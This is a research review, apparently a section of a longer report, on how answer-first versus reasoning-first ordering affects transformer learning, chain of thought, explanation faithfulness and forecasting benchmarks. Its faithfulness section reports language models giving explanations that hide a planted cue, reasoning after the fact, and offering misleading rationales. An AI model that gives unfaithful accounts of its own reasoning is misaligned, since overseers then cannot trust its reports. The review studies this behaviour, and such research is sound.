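Writing the units digit first is not always enough for a model to learn multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written in the reverse format. The model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and a 12-layer network did no better.

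Long multiplication explains which digits are hard. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. The running total for column k is

Tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The answer digit is the last digit of Tₖ, and the remaining digits are the carry. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

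When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units column needs one product and the thousands column needs four, plus a carry that depends on six more. Carries in this multiplication can be as high as 35, and they are harder to work out from the digits already written than carries in addition. Recovering one means adding up the products in earlier columns again.

Bai and colleagues found that the network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. Zhao and colleagues also saw models learn products from both ends, but their problems multiplied by a single digit, so each column needed at most one new product.

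Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network to predict the running total for each column from its internal activations while it learned to write the answer. The text still contained only the factors and the product, but accuracy rose to 99%. So two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers silently. When trained on the answers alone, the network had reached only a partial solution, and adding ten more layers had not helped.

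*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to need information from far away only because people write numbers in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But someone who lays out the grid has already done part of the work, and language models have to learn from text written in lines.

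### Deleting the written steps gradually

Networks can also learn to multiply silently by starting with the steps written out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call their method stepwise internalisation. For 12 × 34, it works like this:

1. Train the model to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. All the numbers are in the reverse format, so the text after the equals sign is "84+063=804".
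2. Delete the first token of the steps and continue training. The model now has to write "4+063=804".
3. Keep deleting from the left until only the answer remains.

At each stage the network has to do slightly more work internally, while the remaining steps still guide it. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on 808,000 examples for each problem size.

| Digits in each factor | Answer only, from the start | Steps deleted gradually | Steps written out |
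|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The second and third columns differ only in how the model was trained. In both, the trained model reads two numbers and immediately writes their product. For nine-digit factors, the model trained on written steps had learned to do 246 tokens of them internally, and it answered about 11 times as fast as a model that wrote them out.

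Bai and colleagues examined a two-layer network trained this way on four-digit factors. Each first-layer head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. Second-layer heads then collected the products needed for the current digit. A probe could read the running totals from this network far more accurately than from the one trained on bare answers.

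The training is fragile. Deng and colleagues normally deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, and on seven-digit factors the model failed when they deleted 16. Deleting from the right also worked much worse than deleting from the left. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the network has only a few positions left in which to compute them. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, just one learned nine-digit multiplication. With 11-digit factors, the model still needed some of the steps written out.

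Models can learn long multiplication without written steps. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits almost perfectly from 300,000 answer-only examples, using zero-padding and the reverse format. A version of the same method reached 15 digits. Deng and colleagues' answer-only model was the same size and had more than twice as many examples, but it almost never multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly. One difference is that its training data contained only five-digit factors, while the earlier study, like Sato and colleagues', mixed short and long ones. As in Frydenlund's path-finding experiments, the easier problems may have provided intermediate stages that the hard ones lack.

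An answer key that runs from easy exercises to hard ones could therefore teach a derivation that a list of equally hard answers would not. Ordinary text rarely provides a sequence as orderly as Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion of steps, and even that method achieved less outside arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Mistral 7B got 38% right after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual deletion and 68% when it wrote out its steps. The figures for Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, were 28%, 31% and 74%.

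## Answer before explanation and explanation before answer in training and prompting

Reversing the digits of a sum changes only their order. A fair test of order with English explanations must likewise keep the explanation the same and move only the answer. Several experiments have come close to this. In these experiments, worked explanations placed after the answer give little or no benefit in a prompt, but in training data they can improve a model's answers even if the model never writes an explanation when tested.

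### Worked examples in a prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) includes an early test of how the order of reasoning and answer affects accuracy. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt (eight for most of the maths problems), each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. In one variation, the reasoning came after the answer. The model copied this format, so it answered each new question before writing any reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

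| Task | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5% | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| MAWPS, a mostly easier set of word problems | 43.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 5.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is still heads up | 49.0% | 99.6% | 50.2% |

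When the examples in its prompt gave the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA did about as well as with no reasoning. If chain-of-thought prompts helped only by activating relevant knowledge, the examples should have helped in either order, because the model had read all of them before it answered. The gains must therefore have come from the steps the model wrote before answering the new question. A row of dots before the answer did not help either, so the content of those steps mattered.

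Newer models make this comparison harder because they often reason in writing even when asked only for an answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. To force an immediate answer, they began the answer for the model and stopped the model after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 percentage points from chain of thought over the answers it gave when only instructed to answer directly, and 16.0 points over its forced answers. An answer-first test that relies on an instruction alone may therefore include a good deal of reasoning before the answer.

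Order also affects responses to questions with no correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put questions about affordable housing to three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, or a brief explanation followed by a choice.

| Model | Same choice as with no explanation, when the choice came first | Same choice, when the explanation came first |
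|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

When Gemma explained first, all its changed answers moved in the same direction, so the explanation did more than add random variation. Phi-4 changed about a fifth of its choices even when it chose before writing any explanation, so either the request for an explanation or chance must have caused those changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites evidence that asking for an explanation can also lower accuracy.

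### Training on explanations that follow the answer

Training on a text changes a model's parameters, but putting the same text in a prompt does not. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested the two orders in distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on text from a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, read each question with its correct answer and wrote a short explanation. Some students learned to write the explanation before the answer, and others after it. At test time, a student that answers first can stop after the answer, so it gets no help from written reasoning.

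The questions came from three multiple-choice sets about everyday knowledge. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and its explanation is that bodybuilders are usually stronger. The table gives each student's accuracy averaged over the three sets.

| What the student learned to write | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
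| Explanation, then answer | 67.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 36.4% | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 70.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% |
| Answer, then 15 key words from the explanation | 72.5% | 76.4% | 73.7% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 61.2% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Explanations after the answer raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points over training on answers alone. They also beat explanations before the answer for every student on every set of questions, though sometimes by less than a point.

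Shuffling the words of the explanation barely mattered when it came after the answer, but when it came first, the student models did far worse than those trained on answers alone. On the set with two options per question, GPT-2 got only 33% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer. In a similar test with masked words, the student models often kept writing masks until they reached the length limit.

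The key words were the ones that most influenced the answer in a GPT-2 student that explained before answering. They worked about as well as the full explanation, even in random order. Words that only resembled the answer gave almost no benefit, so the extra text has to contain information about the particular question to help.

These students may have learned which facts connect a question to its answer, such as that strength helps in throwing, and evidently did not need to learn a line of reasoning. Such facts are enough to answer many everyday questions, but not to do long multiplication, where the steps depend on one another.

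Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how early the answer appeared inside GPT-2 by decoding a prediction from each layer, using questions that every version of the student answered correctly. In students trained to explain after answering, the correct answer had a probability above 60% by layer 32 for 80% of these questions. Students trained to explain first reached that level at about layer 39, and students trained without explanations at about layer 44. So training on explanations that follow the answer changed the computation that led to it, although Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully worked out how.

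### The same explanation in both orders

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, trained models that answer questions about images. Each training example appeared twice with the same explanation, once before the answer and once after it. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and three tasks:

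- A-OKVQA asks questions that require general knowledge as well as the image. People wrote its explanations.
- e-SNLI-VE asks whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Qwen wrote the explanations after being given the correct label.
- Winoground asks for the right match between images and captions that use the same words to describe different relations. Qwen wrote these explanations too.

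The table shows accuracy, except in the e-SNLI-VE rows, which show the F1 score for contradictions. Missed contradictions and false alarms both lower that score. The Winoground rows show the average across its four subtasks.

| Task | Model | Untrained, explanation first | Untrained, answer first | Trained, explanation first | Trained, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, easier questions | Qwen | 86.2 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
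| | LLaVA | 76.7 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradictions | Qwen | 79.2 | 52.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| | LLaVA | 62.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| Winoground | Qwen | 71.3 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| | LLaVA | 37.1 | 46.7 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

Before this training, order sometimes made a large difference, but the better order depended on the model. Some of the difference arose because Qwen more often broke the required format or declined to choose any of the options when it explained first. Training removed most of these errors and most of the gap. On e-SNLI-VE, the trained models scored 1 to 5 points higher on every label when they answered first.

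On A-OKVQA's harder set, untrained Qwen scored 80.0% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first. The set has only 70 questions, so the gap is three questions.

Each trained model learned from both orders, so these results show the effect of the order in which a model writes, not which order is better for training. The comparison also has no model trained on answers alone, so it can't confirm the benefit that Wadhwa and colleagues found.

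Liang and colleagues propose testing whether explanations reflect a model's reasoning by checking whether its answers agree between the two orders. But their own data show that agreement can come from a bias. On one Winoground subtask, untrained LLaVA nearly always chose the first image in either order, so its answers agreed 98.7% of the time but were correct only 0.8% of the time. Conversely, an explanation that helps should sometimes change the answer when it comes first, which lowers agreement.

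Order can also make almost no difference. In *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), models classified a text, copied the words that supported the classification and then wrote an explanation. The researchers found no significant differences when the models instead wrote the explanation before copying the evidence, in three tasks in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The overlap between the evidence chosen in the two orders averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical selections (the figure in the main text is 0.78). The classification came first in both versions, so the study tested only the order of the evidence and the explanation.

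The language of the explanation mattered much more. For Hindi texts in one task, removing the evidence changed the classification 72% of the time when the model had to explain in Hindi and 46% when it had to explain in English. The evidence came before the explanation, but the prompt already specified the explanation's language. As with Phi-4's housing choices, an instruction about a later explanation can influence what a model writes first.

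### How a later explanation can improve an earlier answer

When a model answers first, its answer cannot depend on an explanation it has not yet written. During training, however, the text already includes the explanation, and the training loss on the explanation can change how the network computes the answer.

The link is attention, through which later positions read the network's internal state at the position where it predicts the answer. Call that state h. If the explanation has n tokens, the total loss responds to a small change in h as follows:

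dL/dh = dL(answer)/dh + dL(token 1)/dh + … + dL(token n)/dh

The first term favours features that help predict the answer, and the other terms favour features that later positions can use to predict the explanation. In the baseball question, representing the idea that strength matters would help the network choose the bodybuilder now and predict the word "strength" a few tokens later.

A feature that helps only with the explanation could instead take up capacity that the answer needs. Whether training makes a network prepare such features is the subject of Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They distinguish two reasons why an internal state might contain information about later text:

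- In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the next token because it will help later.
- In the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same features turn out to be useful later.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Later positions in these models can still read earlier internal states, but the losses at later positions cannot change how the network computes those states. Any advantage of ordinary training over myopic training measures pre-caching.

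The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers. At each position, it must output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, depending on a random switch. Computing sin(10x) as each number arrives makes the later sums easy but does not help with the output at that position. When every output was a sum, the ordinary network's error was 0.007, while the myopic network's was 1.26, the same error as from always answering zero. Ordinary training still produced this preparation when only one output in a hundred was a sum.

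On ordinary text, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's smallest size on 64-token web passages. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of about 0.17 bits. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So most of the useful information in earlier states was there without training them to help with later predictions, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation for small models.

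The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so the experiment partly measures how much of an existing ability they lost. The 64-token passages also leave little room for an answer followed by a long explanation.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. Because a transformer shares its parameters across positions, a feature it learns for one position tends to appear at others, even where it is useless. They also prove that the training signal for any internal state divides exactly into a direct part, a pre-cached part and a shared part.

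Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap between ordinary and myopic training than Wu and colleagues did. Their small models, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two studies used different texts, models and methods of myopic training. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the parameters that attention uses to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, so their myopic models had less opportunity to learn how to use earlier text, which may account for part of the gap.

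Preparation seems to matter more for some features than others. The models learned parts of speech and other simple grammar about equally well without it. In Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have unusually strong or weak effects on later tokens, relative to their effect on the next token. The features that mattered most for later predictions differed from those that best revealed which tokens would come up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that a model's ability to look ahead comes mainly from breadcrumbs.

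The gains from explanations in distillation could come from pre-caching or from circuit sharing. When a student learns to continue "bodybuilders typically have more" with "strength", it changes parameters that it also uses to choose an answer, so it could benefit without preparing anything for the explanation. A version of myopic training would help separate the two. Researchers would let the explanation's loss train the parameters at its own positions, but block its effect on the states that produce the answer. If accuracy still rose by 7 to 10 points, circuit sharing would be enough to explain the gain.

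### Whether the explanation reports the computation

When a model writes an explanation after an answer, it generates the explanation in further forward passes, with the answer already in its context. Training on answer-first text uses teacher forcing, so the model learns to predict each explanation from the answer in the text rather than from its own answer. This can teach it to justify correct answers that it would not have reached.

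These explanations can leave out a cue that influenced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) began multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When the models then explained their choices, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% did in the fourth.

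This doesn't establish that the explanations came from an unrelated process, because the network might use its internal record of the cue while writing an explanation without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh tested this by changing internal states while the models explained themselves. In the strongest case, a direction that encoded the cue very accurately also had a large effect on what the model was about to write. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. One other model passed a version of the test, though the sizes of the changes were not well matched. Eftekharizadeh concludes that reuse of the original computation is "not established".

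An explanation that comes before an answer did not necessarily produce it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning partway and asking for the answer. If the answer had already stopped changing, the remaining steps were probably written to fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserted a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, and reports that models often reason after the fact.

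An explanation's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with a rationale made their edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

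The best current test of what explanations are worth asks whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics, and explain their answers. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects. It made one prediction after seeing only the original answer and another after also seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

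gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

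Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the new case wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This test has an advantage over planted cues, which stop being informative once models learn to ignore them. But it measures whether an explanation predicts behaviour, which an explanation can do without describing the computation behind a particular answer. For example, a model that usually gives great weight to age could cite age based on general information about its own tendencies. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so their main results combine the two orders.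 Scoring the orders separately would show whether explanations predict a model's behaviour better when written before the answer than after it.

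## How much abstracts, headlines and other ordinary text reward derivation

In most of the experiments above, the question determined the answer. But much of what abstracts and headlines state first is something the author had to observe.

### Derivable and reported results

A derivable result, such as a sum or a logical deduction, follows from the text before it and general knowledge. A reported result is something the author observed, such as a measurement or an event. A model can forecast a reported result but can't derive it. For example, the sum of 128 and 367 has to be 495, but a trial of a new drug could have succeeded or failed.

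A model's average loss on a result is the entropy of that result, given the earlier text, plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. If the result can be derived from that text, its entropy is zero, so a model that reasons well enough can remove all the loss. A reported result, such as the outcome of a drug trial, has entropy above zero, and reasoning can't remove that part of the loss. Suppose the best possible forecaster reads the plans of many trials and predicts success or failure with 70% confidence each time. Its average loss is 0.88 bits per trial, compared with 1 bit for guessing at even odds, so reasoning could reduce the loss by at most 0.12 bits.

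One sentence can contain both observations and results that follow from them, and the order of its parts determines which numbers are which. In "Readmissions fell from 40 of 200 patients to 30 of 200, a reduction of 25%", the 40 and the 30 are observations, and the 25% follows from them. If an abstract instead has "Readmissions fell by 25%, from 40 of 200 patients to 30 of 200", the 25% is an observation, and a model that has read it and the 40 can work out the 30. Putting the conclusion first therefore shifts some of the derivation from the main number to a number after it.

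Whether a statement can be derived depends on the information available to the predictor, not on how the author learned it. A reporter may write that the Moon covered the Sun at 11:14 after watching it happen, but a model with precise enough information about the orbits could have calculated the time. Court rulings are only partly derivable, because the facts and the law narrow the possible outcomes but two judges may still disagree.

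### BrainBench

Abstracts usually describe the background and method before the finding, so researchers can use them to test how well a model predicts reported results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built such a test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. For each of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and method but a different finding. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" and adjust the other results to match.

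The task is to pick the real abstract from two versions. The human participants were 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience, who each judged nine pairs. The researchers took each model's choice to be the version on which it had lower perplexity, rather than asking it to choose. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the model's average loss in bits.

| Participant or model | Correct choices |
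|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract | 66.2% |
| 15 language models with 6.7 to 180 billion parameters (average) | 81.4% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.5% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience | 63% |

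All 15 models beat the human average, and those with about 7 billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Versions trained for conversation did worse than the base models they came from. Further training on neuroscience papers raised Mistral-7B's score by 3%.

These scores imply a modest reduction in loss. A calibrated forecaster that is right 81.4% of the time, with equal confidence on every pair, has a loss 0.31 bits lower per choice than guessing would give. The reduction is 0.05 bits at the neuroscientists' accuracy of 63.4%. The models' reduction would be somewhat larger if they were well calibrated, because their confidence varied and they were right more often when it was high.

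To check whether the altered versions simply read less naturally than the originals, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that contained a changed result. Accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they replaced sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield. So the models were using the background and method of the particular study, along with some general knowledge of the field.

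### Could the models have memorised the abstracts?

Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing how well each model predicted a passage and how well an ordinary compression program shrank it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the check seems unable to detect text that a model was trained on only once, since for models with known training data, scientific papers inside the training set scored much the same as papers outside it.

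Abstracts from early 2023 were no easier for the models than later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03 for the three largest models.

The best control is a model whose whole training set is known. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience published from 2002 to 2022. The model scored 63%, level with the experts, on findings published after its training data ended. It used a tokenizer built from neuroscience text, which splits fewer technical terms into pieces. Training with GPT-2's usual tokenizer worked less well.

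The GPT-2 result also limits how much reasoning BrainBench can require. The model has 12 layers and was trained only on neuroscience text, so it is unlikely to have matched the experts by a long chain of inference. It probably learned which findings tend to go with which methods, brain regions and diseases. Luo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that prediction in neuroscience depends on many noisy signals and that chain of thought would therefore not help.

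### Abstracts read backward

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) reversed every character in the same neuroscience papers and trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the result. These models process an abstract from its last letter to its first, so the findings come before the method. They scored slightly higher on BrainBench than models trained in the usual direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their loss on the text was higher. The difficulty of an abstract for these models also correlated less with its difficulty for people (0.05, compared with 0.13 for the forward models).

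The forward and backward models used different tokenizers, which might have helped the backward ones. But the later comparison by Luo and colleagues used one tokenizer throughout and also found similar accuracy in both directions.

A backward model reads the finding before the method, so it can't predict the finding from the method. It can only find the method more or less predictable given the finding. BrainBench therefore measures how well the parts of an abstract fit together, and a model can do well on it without predicting the finding in advance. Forward models also get some help from later text. They sometimes gave the wrong version a higher probability at the first changed passage but favored the right one by the end, after reading the other results.

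The scores also shouldn't be treated as pure forecasting because authors write the background knowing what they found, so they mention the brain regions and theories that turned out to matter. A model can learn to use these choices as hints. This can lower the loss on an abstract, but it would not work on a study plan written before the experiment.

### Forecasting AI experiments

Researchers have run similar tests on AI research, where outcomes are plentiful and usually come as a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two ideas did better in experiments. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better.

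Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past ideas raised its accuracy on later ideas to 77%. The training examples were about as short as conclusion-first text can be. Each described two ideas and then named the winner, without giving reasons. This is direct evidence that learning to predict results can improve a model's immediate judgements. At 77% accuracy, a calibrated forecaster's log loss is 0.22 bits per pair lower than if it gave both ideas even odds.

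Fine-tuning on written reasoning lowered accuracy to about 48%. The model generated that reasoning itself while performing close to chance, so the reasoning may have contained little worth learning. But the result also fits the suspicion that predicting experimental results depends more on accumulated patterns than on steps someone could write out.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models equalled or beat frontier models at comparing ideas in natural language processing. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted how much untried changes would improve an AI system. Giving the models records of earlier experiments on the same system improved their ranking of the changes in all five settings and raised the average rank correlation by 0.27. With those records, the models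 also beat two standard statistical methods.

Recognising a result can be much easier than forecasting it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether models can use a training run's settings to predict how it will go. Given the finished learning curves, the strongest models matched them to their settings with 82–86% accuracy. When the researchers used the models' forecasts to do the matching, accuracy was near chance. BrainBench may overstate forecasting ability for a similar reason, since a model can give the real finding a higher probability than the altered one even when both probabilities are tiny.

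All these tests depend on keeping the results out of the training data. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), which uses perplexity to measure how surprising a paper is, warns that leaked results would undermine the measure and that leaks will become more likely as developers update their models.

### Headlines and opening sentences

Openings that state results before the reasons for them should be hard to predict. The earliest measurements, in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Genzel and Charniak, 2002), seemed to show the opposite. The paper found that later sentences in newspaper articles were harder to predict than earlier ones.

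Their models read each sentence on its own, without the rest of the article. Genzel and Charniak proposed that writers convey information at a constant rate, so that each word is equally hard to predict for a reader who remembers everything so far. In symbols,

H(word given sentence and article so far) = H(word given sentence) − information from the article so far

The last term grows as the article goes on. If the left side is constant, H(word given sentence) must grow too, and they observed that it did. It grew even for prepositions and words such as "the". One exception was the second sentence of articles in a *Wall Street Journal* set, which was unusually easy to predict. Of these sentences, 1.5% began "the terms were not disclosed".

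This test was indirect because the models of 2002 could not use the whole article. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) reports a direct test with GPT-2 on American and Arabic news. Given all the earlier text, GPT-2 had its highest loss per word at the start of an article. The loss fell steeply at first, then levelled off, kept falling slowly or rose a little, depending on the collection. GPT-3 showed a similar trend on 1,000 *New York Times* articles.

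Openings are therefore hard to predict, but much of the difficulty is unrelated to conclusions. At the first word, a model has no information about the topic, the people involved or even the kind of text. Fine-tuning on news lowered the loss most at the start of articles, and Verma and colleagues suggest this is because the fine-tuned models no longer had to infer what kind of text they were given. They left a separate study of opening paragraphs to future work.

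They also compared models that were given the headline with models that were not. The headline made the first words of the article much easier to predict, but it hardly helped after 100 words. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor that sees the headline first saves as many bits on the article as it would save on the headline by seeing the article first. Adding up the savings over the article's first hundred words or so could therefore give an estimate of how many extra bits it takes to predict the headline when it comes first.

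The same pattern appears at smaller scales. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) found that loss jumps at the start of sentences and paragraphs in several languages. In German and Bengali, access to the earlier text removed about three quarters of the jump between the last word of one sentence and the first word of the next. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) found that a passage's position within its part of a text helps predict the loss. The relations between parts, such as a claim and its evidence, explained more than a division into sentences and paragraphs. Describing text by these relations is closer to what a study of conclusion-first text needs, but it still doesn't separate missing facts from missing reasoning.

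More context helps by smaller and smaller amounts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the entropy of the next token falls with the number n of earlier tokens as

H(n) = H(∞) + A × n^(−γ)

where A and γ are positive constants for a given body of text. Reasoning can't push the average loss below H(n), and even unlimited context can't push it below H(∞).

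Few tokens depend heavily on distant text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counted the tokens in long government reports that Llama-3.1-8B predicted easily with the full text but much less easily with only the last 4,096 tokens. These made up 1.42% of the total. Even a large effect on so few tokens may barely change the average over all tokens, and the same can be true of an effect on tokens that state conclusions.

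### Letting a model think before each token

A more direct way to measure the value of reasoning is to let a model write a thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The gain from the thought, in bits, is

gain = log₂ P(token given text and thought) − log₂ P(token given text)

If a thought raises the probability of the true token from 1/8 to 1/2, the gain is 2 bits. If it lowers the probability, the gain is negative. A thought gives a limited network more computation but adds no facts, so a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it.

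Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B to do this on web pages. Their method has three steps:

1. After every token of the text, the model writes several short thoughts, each between two special markers.
2. A small added network decides how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the ordinary prediction.
3. Training makes a thought more likely if it predicted the next few tokens of the real text better than the other thoughts at that point did.

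The model gets no direct guidance on what a good thought looks like. The reward covers several tokens because the exact next word often matters less than the meaning of the text that follows.

On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction, and the gains were concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict. In the mathematical text that Zelikman and colleagues inspected, thinking helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a chemistry example, a thought about the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen helped the model predict that the procedure would begin with heating the metal. The researchers conjecture that extra thought has little or no effect on most passages of most online text.

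The training also improved answers to questions that the model had not trained on. The table compares two sources of training text.

| Training text | GSM8K word problems | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral 7B) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4, general web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath, technical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Technical pages raised scores on questions more, as one would expect if they contain more tokens that reasoning helps predict. Longer thoughts also raised scores more. But these scores don't measure how many bits the model saved on the web pages themselves.

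### Rewarding correct predictions

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and could already reason at length. They showed it part of a text, had it write eight chains of thought that each ended in a prediction, and gave each prediction a reward of 1 if it matched the real continuation and 0 if it didn't. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They skipped positions where a smaller model was already confident, since reasoning there would waste computation.

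The table shows how often the model predicted correctly on problems it had not trained on. Each column includes only positions where the original model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which rises from left to right.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, immediate prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, thinking first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
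| After the new training, thinking first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

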